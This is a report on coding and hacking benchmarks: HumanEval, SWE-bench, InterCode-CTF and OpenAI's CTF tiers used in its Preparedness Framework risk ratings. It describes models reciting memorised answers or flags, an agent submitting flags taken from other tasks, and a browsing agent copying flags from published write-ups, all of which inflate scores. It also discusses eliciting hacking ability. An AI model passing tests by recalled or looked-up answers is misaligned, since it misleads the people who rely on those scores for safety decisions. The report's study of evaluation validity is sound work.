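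Matton and colleagues found that such data can raise a HumanEval score without making a model better at new problems. They added Evol-Instruct, a popular set of machine-written exercises, to the training of Cohere's Command R. Its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on 161 problems that Cohere had newly commissioned did not change. They also note that a developer can fit its choice of model to the test without using contaminated data, by training several versions and releasing the one with the best HumanEval score.

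Overlap does not prove memorisation, though. Riddell and colleagues describe problems that StarCoderBase failed after seeing ten or more similar solutions in training. In one, from MBPP, the task is to find the closest number smaller than n. The answer is n − 1, but the model wrote something more complicated and wrong. Their plagiarism detector also gave false alarms, such as rating a function that counts values of zero or less as a perfect match for one that counts values of zero or more.

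Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, argue that similar code is often harmless, since good programmers also reuse standard patterns. What matters is whether a model keeps writing the familiar answer after the problem has changed. They altered one piece of logic in each reference solution, wrote a matching new description, and calculated

harmful memorisation index = S × max(0, 1 − A_new / A_old)

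where S is the average similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's new answers and the original solutions, and A_new and A_old are its pass rates on the altered and original problems. To take invented numbers, a model with a similarity of 0.6 whose pass rate falls from 80% to 60% has an index of 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15. A model that copies the old structure but adapts it correctly has an index of zero.

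On MBPP+, the version of MBPP with extra EvalPlus tests, the index for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models fell from 0.07 at 0.5 billion parameters to zero at 32 billion, although the larger models' code still closely resembled the original solutions. On BigCodeBench, a harder set, the index stayed well above zero even for the largest model. Zhang and colleagues did not test HumanEval, but MBPP+ problems are about as basic. Their result makes it unlikely that strong models solve such problems only by reciting answers. Exposure could still add some points, and only a few points separate the top models.

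Testing models on new problems is another way to check for contamination. All 28 models that Matton and colleagues compared did worse on Cohere's 161 problems than on HumanEval, and Mistral Large dropped from first place to fifth. The lower scores are not evidence of contamination, because Cohere had asked for problems that a strong model could not solve. The change in ranking is more suggestive of contamination, but Mistral Large had led GPT-4o on HumanEval by only about three problems.

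### Eight problems left

Suppose a model solves 156 of the 164 problems, or 95%. If the problems are a sample of all the similar ones that somebody could have written, the standard error of the score is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 164) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points, a little under three problems. The usual margin of error is about twice that, so the model's true rate could plausibly be a few points higher or lower.

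Comparing two models problem by problem is more precise, because both take the same test. Problems that both solve or both fail don't show which is better. If the models are equally good, each remaining problem is like a coin toss. The chance that the same model wins five out of five is 1 in 16, and for six out of six it is 1 in 32. To show that it is better than the 95% model by the conventional standard of 1 in 20, a rival must solve at least six of the eight problems that the first model failed and fail none that it passed. If the rival fails one problem that the first model passed, it must solve all eight.

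Some of the last eight may be impossible to solve fairly. Liu and colleagues note that many problem descriptions are vague about which inputs to expect or how to handle errors, so a capable model can interpret one reasonably and still fail.

HumanEval+ only delayed the point at which strong models score near the maximum. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, measured OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 at 89.6% on these stricter tests with a plain prompt. In the same study, GPT-4o scored from 75.0% to 87.8% depending on the instructions that came with the problem, a wider range than the gaps developers used to announce between competing models.

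### Fresh problems and real repositories

LiveCodeBench addresses contamination by continually adding new programming-contest problems and recording when each appeared (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, *Multi-LCB*, 2026). A tester can then use only problems published after a model's training data ends. In *ELABORATION* (2025), a study of contest programming, the average score was 47.4% on problems that models could have seen in training and 37.0% on newer ones. The study suggests memorisation as a cause, though the newer problems may also have been harder.

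A recent problem isn't necessarily new in substance, because contest organisers reuse ideas. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) argues that testing on problems from after the training cutoff may not be enough to measure generalisation, and generates unfamiliar programs instead. Recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did surprisingly well on these programs. This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that strong models do more than recall.

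LiveCodeBench scores have since saturated too, so the testing company Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* results of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5%, and the top three models were about one point apart.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, addresses HumanEval's narrowness. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewing each one, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

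Within two years SWE-bench Verified had all three of HumanEval's faults, as described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or description. The flawed tests were usually too strict, whereas HumanEval's tests had mostly been too lenient. In one task, the hidden tests required a function name that was not in the problem report. Others tested for repairs that the description had left out. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that passed every sound task and no flawed ones would score about 84%.

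OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a detail from a later release of the software that the tests required but the task description did not. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some original repairs or descriptions, and Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked them, OpenAI used a further model to check for leaks and reviewed the clearest cases by hand. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

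OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. The top score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, put the figure at 27.4%, and a separate review by engineers put it at 34.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the test. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests that accept incomplete work, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company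 that ranks models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' saved histories.

Developers have responded in different ways. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench scores for Claude Opus 4.7 but left out problems that the model seemed to have memorised. The SWE Atlas benchmark takes code from public projects, but experts rewrite the task descriptions and graders use a detailed list of criteria. *SWE Atlas* compared successful solutions with the original code and found too little similarity to suggest copying, but acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tests specifically for models, as Chen and colleagues did for HumanEval on a much smaller scale.

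### Small models, controlled comparisons and regression checks

HumanEval can still separate small models. In Liu and colleagues' results, CodeLlama scored 37.8% with 7 billion parameters, 42.7% with 13 billion and 51.8% with 34 billion. The standard error is larger in the middle of the scale, almost 4 points at a score of 50%, so the five-point difference between the two smaller versions could be chance. The 14-point difference between the smallest and largest versions is much more convincing. Both versions also left dozens of problems unsolved, so the test can still measure improvement.

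The benchmark also suits experiments that change one thing and hold the rest constant. It is cheap, any laboratory can run it, and a model's earlier exposure to the problems matters less when researchers compare two prompts for the same model. Jadhav and colleagues used HumanEval+ this way to study how the instructions around a coding request affect the result. They varied the required output format (none, JSON or XML), the role assigned to the model (none, a developer or a senior expert), and the urgency of the request (none, moderate or extreme). Testing all 27 combinations with five OpenAI models on 164 problems took 22,140 answers.

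GPT-4o-mini scored 82.9% when the prompt added only an extremely urgent message, and 73.2% when it combined JSON output, the expert role and moderate urgency. Judging from the published statistics, 22 problems passed only under the first prompt and 6 only under the second, and chance would rarely produce such a difference. But the researchers picked the best single instruction and the worst combination of three after seeing the results, which exaggerates the contrast. GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant differences between prompts.

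Jadhav and colleagues also predicted each combination's score by adding the separate effects of the three instructions to the score for a plain prompt. With the instructions combined, GPT-4o-mini scored 73.2%, which was 12.2 points below its prediction, and they describe this as a large degradation. But the model had scored 73.8% with the plain prompt, so the combination left it about where it started. Each instruction had helped or done no harm on its own, and the benefits disappeared when the researchers combined them. This finding is useful to anyone who tests instructions one at a time, and a benchmark can show it even if it can't rank the best models.

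Developers can also use a saturated test to detect faults. If a model that normally scores about 90% drops to 60%, they should look for a problem in the new version or the software around it. In Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 59.8% with the plain prompt and as much as 91.5% with added instructions. They suggest that a fixed output format complements the model's hidden reasoning. A simpler explanation, which a developer should check first, is that their software may have had trouble finding the program in o3-mini's free-form answers.

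## InterCode-CTF: school-level hacking tasks, from 40% to 95% solved

HumanEval gives a model no chance to run its program and fix it. In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) at Princeton University objected that a typing mistake can therefore ruin an answer, even though a programmer would have corrected it after one run. They wrote software that lets a model run code, read the result and try again. On a set of database questions, GPT-4's success rate rose from 9.1% with one turn to 73.7% with up to ten. Some of that gain probably came from an extra hint after each turn, which showed the model how close it was to the right answer.

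The team then used the software to turn 100 picoCTF puzzles into a hacking benchmark, InterCode-CTF. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in 2023. In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%. Either the earlier tests understated what models could do, or leaked answers inflated the later score, or both.

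### Files, a command line and a hidden flag

Each task consists of an instruction, any files the solver needs, and a hidden flag. The files sit in a container, a kind of sandbox that behaves like a separate Linux computer. The model works there as an agent, running commands and Python code.

Yang and colleagues describe this formally as a partially observable Markov decision process. Each action changes the state of the machine, but the model receives only the output of its command and has to infer the rest of the state. The reward is 1 if the model submits the correct flag and 0 if it runs out of turns. A wrong flag uses up a turn but doesn't end the attempt. The benchmark score is the share of tasks with a reward of 1.

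*Language Agents as Hackers*, also from 2023, describes how Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues chose the puzzles. Two of them solved each puzzle on picoCTF's website, then copied it into a container and solved it again to check that it still worked. They had some CTF experience and described their security skills as rudimentary. The 100 tasks took them six hours, an average of 3.5 minutes each, and the difficult ones took up to 15 minutes.

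This procedure admitted only puzzles that the two researchers could solve, mostly within minutes, whereas picoCTF also has problems that most entrants can't solve. A 95% score on InterCode-CTF therefore doesn't imply a 95% score on picoCTF. Researchers disagree about how hard the benchmark is. Turtayev and colleagues call it high-school level, Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) rates it at the level of a college student, and *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) puts its hardest tasks at the level of a junior security professional.

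One of the easiest tasks asks for a flag stored as plain text in a single file. The instructions give the prefix of picoCTF flags, so a text search is enough to find it. GPT-4 solved the task in four turns, but that success means little because the prompt included the same task and its flag as a worked example.

### GPT-4, Gemini and EnIGMA

GPT-4 had ten turns per task. Its successful attempts took 3.9 turns on average, and it never solved a task after the fourth turn. If its first approach failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes. In one task it found a password in plain text in a program, mistakenly submitted it as the flag, and repeated the same steps until its turns ran out. In a harder task it correctly tried to unscramble a password, but the program it wrote to do so contained a syntax error. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and two open models, which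 could not reliably produce commands the software could run.

They concluded that language agents had basic security knowledge but could not yet carry out multi-step tasks "out-of-the-box". This left open whether a better setup would help, as it already had in one task about a copied disk. GPT-4 failed that task when the description did not mention a suitable set of tools and succeeded when it did.

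Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 on the benchmark for *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (March 2024). According to Turtayev and colleagues, the model solved 24 of 81 tasks. DeepMind concluded in its technical report *Gemini* (2023) that the strongest Gemini 1.0 models could solve various entry-level challenges, but that all of the models struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. Turtayev and colleagues also note that agents in the March 2024 study often identified the right next action but did not rank it first. Such agents would probably do better with more attempts.

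In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues reported that an agent called EnIGMA solved 72 of the 100 tasks. Its harness let it use interactive programs, which stay open and wait for further input, and the researchers credited the result largely to these tools.

Gemini had also improved by then. *Gemma 2* (2024), a DeepMind report on a family of smaller open models, lists 62 of 76 tasks (82%) solved by Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 by Gemini 1.0 Ultra. When Turtayev and colleagues compare their 95% with earlier work, they omit this result and cite only the 24 of 81, which makes the jump in late 2024 look larger than it was.

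### One model, two harnesses

Turtayev and colleagues began with a close copy of the original harness. The agent had ten turns and could see only its last five actions and the first part of any long output. With one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 tasks, the newer GPT-4o solved 26, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 49. Judged by this harness alone, GPT-4o would have seemed worse at hacking than GPT-4.

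In the logs, agents often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. The researchers gave the agent its full history, a few more turns, more software and a fixed output format that the harness could read reliably. They then tried several prompting methods. The most successful was ReAct, in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each action.

With ReAct, GPT-4o solved 71 of the 85 tasks (83%), again with one attempt at each. The baseline used the same model and tasks but solved only 26 (31%), so the extra 45 came from the harness and the prompt. Allowing ten attempts per task in the original harness helped much less, raising GPT-4o's total only to 43.

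The final agent added a planning step by o1-preview and could take up to 30 turns. It solved 76 tasks with one attempt and 81 with five. Because the 95% result relied on two models and multiple attempts, the 83% result better measures the effect of elicitation on GPT-4o.

The researchers changed one feature of the final agent at a time to see which ones mattered. In all the results below, the agent had up to five attempts at each task.

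| Version of the agent | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| Final agent | 81 |
| Planning by GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No added software | 78 |
| Shorter time limit on each command | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original handling of commands, without the fixed format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in place of GPT-4o | 71 |

Most of these losses are only two to four tasks. The same agent could solve a task once and fail it the next time under identical settings, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. The fixed format made a larger difference, which fits the idea that badly formed commands caused much of GPT-4o's poor first score. The researchers never removed ReAct, although they call it their most significant improvement. Allowing five attempts also makes every loss look smaller, because a weakened agent that fails once has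 four more chances to solve the task.

ReAct would not have been an obvious choice in advance. Yang and colleagues had tried it on ordinary command-line tasks with GPT-3.5, and the success rate fell from 46.5% to 20.5%. The comparison was uneven, because the ReAct agent had to decide for itself when it had finished, while the other agent continued until the software confirmed a correct answer. Still, a method that helps one model on one set of tasks may not help with other models or tasks.

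Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect without dropping any tasks. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, they gave GPT-4 Turbo a single attempt at each of the 100 tasks. It solved 39 with the original harness, almost exactly the 2023 result, and 73 with their own harness, CTFAgent, which adds better tools and a store of technical notes taken from competitors' write-ups of past contests. CTFAgent solved 59 without the notes and 61 without the better tools.

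Ji and colleagues also counted the tasks in which the agent correctly identified the weakness, whether or not it reached the flag. Without the notes, the agent identified the weakness in 76 tasks and reached the flag in 59 of them. With the notes, these numbers rose to 82 and 73. So the notes helped the agent more with exploiting weaknesses than with recognising them. Most of CTFAgent's failures came from running out of its 30 turns. Sometimes, after its first idea failed, it filled the remaining turns with irrelevant text, including remarks on the importance of CTF competitions.

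### Eighty-one out of what?

The results so far, with DeepMind's most recent score, look like this:

| Agent | Year | Solved | Tasks used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original harness | 2023 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Gemini 1.0, DeepMind's harness | 2024 | 24 | 81 | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepMind's harness | 2024 | 62 | 76 | 82% |
| EnIGMA | 2024 | 72 | 100 | 72% |
| GPT-4o and o1-preview, Palisade's harness | 2024 | 81 | 85 | 95% |
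| GPT-4 Turbo, CTFAgent | 2025 | 73 | 100 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind's harness | 2025 | 74 | 76 | 97% |

Almost everything differs from row to row. The models span two years of progress. GPT-4 Turbo had one attempt per task, Palisade's agent had five, and DeepMind allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro between 5 and 30, depending on the task's difficulty. *Gemma 2* states that DeepMind's scores are not comparable with those reported outside the company because, for security reasons, DeepMind leaves out tasks that need internet access.

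Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks. Twelve depended on online resources that were no longer available, two required the solver to look at an image, and one asked about a website that had since changed. Removing an impossible task is reasonable, since failing it would not measure skill. That reason doesn't apply to the two image tasks, because a person could have solved them and the agent could not.

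The 81 tasks the agent solved are 81% of the original 100. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 81% to 96%, depending on how many of the 15 missing tasks it could have solved. Even so, its 95% on Palisade's 85 tasks is higher than any score EnIGMA could have had on them. EnIGMA solved 72 tasks altogether, so it solved at most 72 of the 85, or 85%. It may have solved as few as 57, or 67%, if its 72 included all 15 tasks that Palisade left out.

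The size of DeepMind's set is less clear. Turtayev and colleagues write that DeepMind excluded the same 15 tasks and seven more, which would leave 78. But they give DeepMind's result as 24 of 81, and DeepMind's later reports use 76 tasks.

The exclusions also fell unevenly across the types of puzzle:

| Category | Original tasks | GPT-4 solved (2023) | Palisade's tasks | Palisade solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
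| General skills | 33 | 20 | 29 | 29 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 7 | 26 | 25 |
| Cryptography | 19 | 4 | 15 | 14 |
| Forensics | 15 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Web exploitation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In its summary of the work, Palisade Research says that the agent solved 100% of the tasks in three categories: general skills, binary exploitation and web exploitation. Binary exploitation had only one task, because three of the original four were among the tasks dropped. Ji and colleagues kept all four and solved two, even after trying o1-preview on the tasks that GPT-4 Turbo had failed. Web exploitation had two tasks, and GPT-4 had already solved both in 2023. The original container had no browser, so Yang and colleagues could not include many of picoCTF's web puzzles.

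The evidence of improvement is much stronger for reverse engineering and cryptography, where the agent went from solving 11 tasks to solving 39. These two categories and general skills make up 70 of Palisade's 85 tasks. The benchmark provides little evidence about breaking into websites or exploiting memory errors, two skills that matter a great deal in real attacks.

### Flags the agent already had

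Turtayev and colleagues were suspicious of how large their own improvement was. When stuck, an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo had occasionally submitted flags from other tasks. In another case, an agent went to a web address from a different task, found the flag there and submitted it for its assigned task. The address most likely came from the model's training data.

To test for contamination, the researchers asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, giving it 12 turns for each. It produced nine correct flags, which cover eight different puzzles because the researchers had kept two identical tasks for consistency with earlier work.

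Seven of the nine flags came within one or two turns, which Turtayev and colleagues took as a sign that those tasks were straightforward. But a memorised flag would also come out at once, so a quick answer could mean either an easy task or a remembered one. The form of the flags could help distinguish the two, because several of those printed in *Language Agents as Hackers* end in eight random-looking characters. A model that gave one of these without looking at the puzzle would almost certainly be remembering it. Turtayev and colleagues do not say whether any of the nine were of this kind. They describe the evidence as inconclusive and think it likely that OpenAI's models had seen part of the benchmark, but they still believe that the gains from better elicitation are genuine.

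The nine recited flags alone could not account for the 95% score. If the agent's 81 successes included all nine of those tasks, removing them from the test leaves 72 of 76 solved, which is still 95%. Counting them as failures instead gives 72 of 85, or 85%.

Palisade's check could detect only flags that a model can recite. A model that has read a competitor's write-up may remember the steps but not the flag. It would then obtain the flag by working through the puzzle in the container, and neither the score nor the check would show that it had seen the solution before. Nobody has measured how common this is on InterCode-CTF.

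### Hidden ability or leaked answers

The main evidence for hidden ability comes from comparing results for the same model. GPT-4o had the same training data when it solved 26 tasks as when it solved 71. If that data included the answers, they were not enough to get it past 26 in the original harness. Ji and colleagues reported a rise from 39 to 73, which supports the same conclusion.

Palisade Research goes further and attributes the benchmark's reputation for difficulty to poor elicitation. But Palisade did not test Gemini 1.0, so its results don't show that poor elicitation alone explains why DeepMind solved only 24 of 81 tasks with that model. A weak harness may have held Gemini back, but it was also an older model than the ones Palisade tested.

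Leaked answers could still have contributed to the gains from a better harness. Writing out its reasoning may help a model recall a partly memorized write-up, and more turns give it more chances to try what it recalls. The within-model comparisons show that the original harness understated what GPT-4o could do on these 85 tasks, but not how much of the gain would carry over to new puzzles.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model solved 19% of a different set of high-school-level CTF tasks, with ten attempts at each. Turtayev and colleagues cite it as an example of the view that leading models can't do cybersecurity, which they say their own results contradict. Either OpenAI failed to draw out the model's full ability, or its tasks were harder, or fewer of their solutions had leaked. A fair comparison would run both harnesses on the same unpublished puzzles. Researchers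 have also entered AI agents in live picoCTF contests, which come closer to that than a fixed set from 2023.

DeepMind uses CTF results only as evidence of what a model can't do. *Gemini 2.5* says that poor performance rules out the ability to fully automate attacks. That inference depends on good elicitation, since a poor score caused by a weak harness would give false reassurance. An inflated score would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which could lead to unnecessary safeguards.

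Palisade Research worries most about false reassurance, since attackers with a better method could already be using abilities the public tests have missed. It says its approach is open to anyone with basic programming knowledge, but also that eliciting the ability took significant effort. The team improved the agent over several weeks, partly by installing software the model had tried to use, and tested the final version on the same tasks, so some of the 95% may reflect this tuning. An attacker with one particular target could tune an agent in the same way, so the tuned score may be more relevant for judging that threat.

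### After 95%

Turtayev and colleagues called the benchmark saturated and recommended harder ones. The following year, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of the 76 tasks, hardly more than Gemini 2.0 had, and DeepMind wrote that the benchmark now did little to distinguish its models. In the same round of tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 1 of 13 challenges from Hack The Box, a training platform with more realistic targets.

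Neither Yang and colleagues nor Turtayev and colleagues report giving the 100 tasks to high-school students, so Palisade's conclusion that language models "have surpassed the high school level" is based only on picoCTF's intended audience. The scores show only that, by the end of 2024, an agent built from commercially available models could solve nearly all of the puzzles, which had taken two researchers a few minutes each.

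Like HumanEval, InterCode-CTF can still distinguish between weaker models. In *Gemma 2*, a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 12 of 76 tasks and a newer 27-billion-parameter model solved 34. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* still used the benchmark in September 2026 to test models small enough to run on a user's own machine.

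## OpenAI's high-school CTF tier in its risk assessments

OpenAI also tested its models on high-school hacking puzzles to help decide whether they were safe to release. GPT-4o's 19% score in 2024, mentioned in the previous section, comes from this in-house test. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 89%, and by the end of that year the company had stopped reporting high-school results. For part of this period, however, the high-school score played no role in OpenAI's risk ratings, according to the company.

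### Three tiers, sorted by an in-house expert

OpenAI published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models. It tested GPT-4o on 172 tasks from hacking competitions, covering web applications, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. Later cards describe a set of "over a hundred" tasks and add a miscellaneous category. The tasks are divided into high school, collegiate and professional tiers. The model worked as an agent on a Linux machine with common security tools installed. In the tests of late 2024 and January 2025, it could use those tools for up to 60 rounds per attempt.

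OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity expert sorted the tasks by the knowledge and skills that each seemed to require. The expert also decided which tasks involved "non-trivial exploitation", the main requirement for including a task in the set. This meant that solving the task took at least two steps and more than copying a textbook example.

The tier labels are therefore based on expert judgement, not on the results of human competitors. The organisers of picoCTF know what share of entrants solved each puzzle, but OpenAI reports no such figures for its tiers. It also doesn't state in its cards how many tasks each tier contains.

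Early results gave some reason to doubt that the tiers were ordered by difficulty. In OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024, the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini solved a few professional tasks and no collegiate ones. OpenAI explained that the professional tier was much larger and more varied, and that most of the models' solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. For one challenge, the organisers expected an advanced Python technique, and every public solution guide used it, but a simple technique also worked. A task in the professional tier can therefore have a solution that needs much less skill.

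### How a score became a risk level

The tests got their role from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a safety policy with four levels of cyber risk:

- Low: the model helps attackers only with work other than programming, such as translation or data analysis, and can't meaningfully carry out parts of an attack.
- Medium: the model makes attackers much more productive at important tasks, for example by more than doubling their speed.
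- High: without human help, the model can find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets, or carry out a complete attack from a detailed plan.
- Critical: without human help, the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in any software project. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal.

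OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if that risk was High or lower. Its Preparedness team used "indicators" to match test results to risk levels. When a result reached or approached an indicator's threshold, the Safety Advisory Group, which draws on staff from across the company, examined the evidence and determined the risk level. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, which the board could overturn.

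CTF scores fitted these definitions poorly. The Medium level concerns how much faster a person can work with the model's help. The 2023 policy included a made-up scorecard with a suitable test, which measures how much ChatGPT's help improves people's scores in a CTF. The system cards instead report how many tasks the model solves alone, but a model that solves few could still save a professional a great deal of time.

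OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped the Low and Medium levels, which the company said had played no operational part in its work. It redefined the other two for cybersecurity:

- High: the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.
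- Critical: with tools but no human help, the model can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems. As in 2023, a model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on well-defended targets from only a high-level goal.

A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the policy requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The policy covers harms that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

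Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. If a model's scores stay below them, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude, without further study, that the model is not High. The group can also ask for deeper study, and it considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. The system cards don't give the CTF scores that serve as thresholds.

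*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High definition for cybersecurity vague. It also objects to the word "automating", because AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it can replace them. The old Medium level had covered that kind of help. OpenAI later gave a more concrete reading of High in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. A model qualifies if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Including assistance answers part of the objection.

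### The scores, from GPT-4o to o3

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved within the allowed number of attempts.

| Model tested | Card | Attempts | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 12 | 28.7% | 0% | 3.9% | Low |
| o1-preview, near-final version | September 2024 | 12 | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% | Low |
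| o1-preview, final version | September 2024 | 12 | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% | Low |
| o1-preview, updated method | December 2024 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | 12 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 12 | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, no browsing | February 2025 | 12 | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |
| Deep research, with browsing | February 2025 | 12 | 92% | 91% | 70% | Medium |
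| o4-mini | April 2025 | 12 | 80% | 55% | 41% | Not High |
| o3 | April 2025 | 12 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Not High |

OpenAI gave GPT-4o ten attempts per task and later models twelve, but the two extra attempts explain little of the rise in scores. If attempts are independent and a model fails all ten attempts at a task with probability f, it would fail all twelve with probability f^1.2. A model that scores 19% with ten attempts would then average at most 1 − 0.81^1.2, or about 22%, with twelve.

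Changes to the model version and the test method had larger effects. OpenAI first tested a near-final version of o1-preview, which solved 26.7% of the school tasks, and then the final version, which solved 43.0%. Three months later, OpenAI's second *o1 System Card* (2024) listed o1-preview at 50%. It said that the results "differ slightly" from the earlier ones because of an updated method, which it did not describe. If the new figures are for the final version, the new method raised the score by 7 points in the school tier and from 0% to 25% in the collegiate tier.

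The full o1 model then scored below o1-preview in all three tiers. OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview's better instruction-following, so the test partly measured how well a model worked within the harness. o1's system card again described a near-final version. Zvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the card largely didn't test the model OpenAI had released. The complaint has some merit, because o1-preview had gained 16 points in the high-school tier between its near-final and final versions.

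By the time of the *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI had also fixed some tasks, fewer than 10% of the set, that had failed to start or had other bugs, so the older models' scores might be too low.

Deep research, an agent for online investigation based on an early version of o3, created a different problem because it could search the web for answers. In OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, the company reports many attempts in which the agent found a crucial step, or the flag itself, in a published write-up of the same challenge. To measure the effect, OpenAI removed those attempts and recalculated the share of single attempts that succeeded:

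| Tier | All attempts, with browsing | After removing attempts that found hints or answers |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

The corrected rates were within the margin of error of the agent's results without browsing. OpenAI concluded that looked-up answers explained most of the gain from browsing. The high-school tier was affected least, perhaps because the agent could already solve many of those tasks unaided.

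In its o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI plotted only results without browsing. The card's web copy is dated March 1, 2024, but that date is wrong because the card applies the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the month the card came out. In August 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5's CTF results as comparable to o3's and no better than those of earlier releases.

### What twelve attempts do to a score

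Starting with the deep research system card, OpenAI ran 16 complete attempts (rollouts) at each task and reported pass@12. The standard formula from the HumanEval section would work as follows.

There are C(16, 12) = 1,820 ways to choose twelve of the 16 rollouts. If one rollout succeeded, C(15, 12) = 455 of the choices leave it out, so the task scores

1 − 455/1,820 = 0.75

If two rollouts succeeded, only C(14, 12) = 91 choices leave out both, and the task scores

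1 − 91/1,820 = 0.95

A task solved in three of 16 rollouts scores 99.3%, and a task solved in five or more scores 100%, because fewer than twelve rollouts failed. A model that solved every task exactly once in 16 rollouts would score 75%, although 15 out of 16 of its attempts had failed.

The cards say that OpenAI records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", but they don't state that it uses this formula. The phrase could mean that OpenAI runs batches of 16 rollouts with different settings and reports the best batch. It could also mean that OpenAI picks the twelve most successful of the 16 rollouts, in which case a single success would score 100% and the measure would really be pass@16.

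The number of attempts allowed can make a large difference. The deep research card reports that, with browsing, the agent succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts at professional tasks and solved 70% of those tasks within twelve attempts. For high-school tasks, the figures were 62.9% and 92%.

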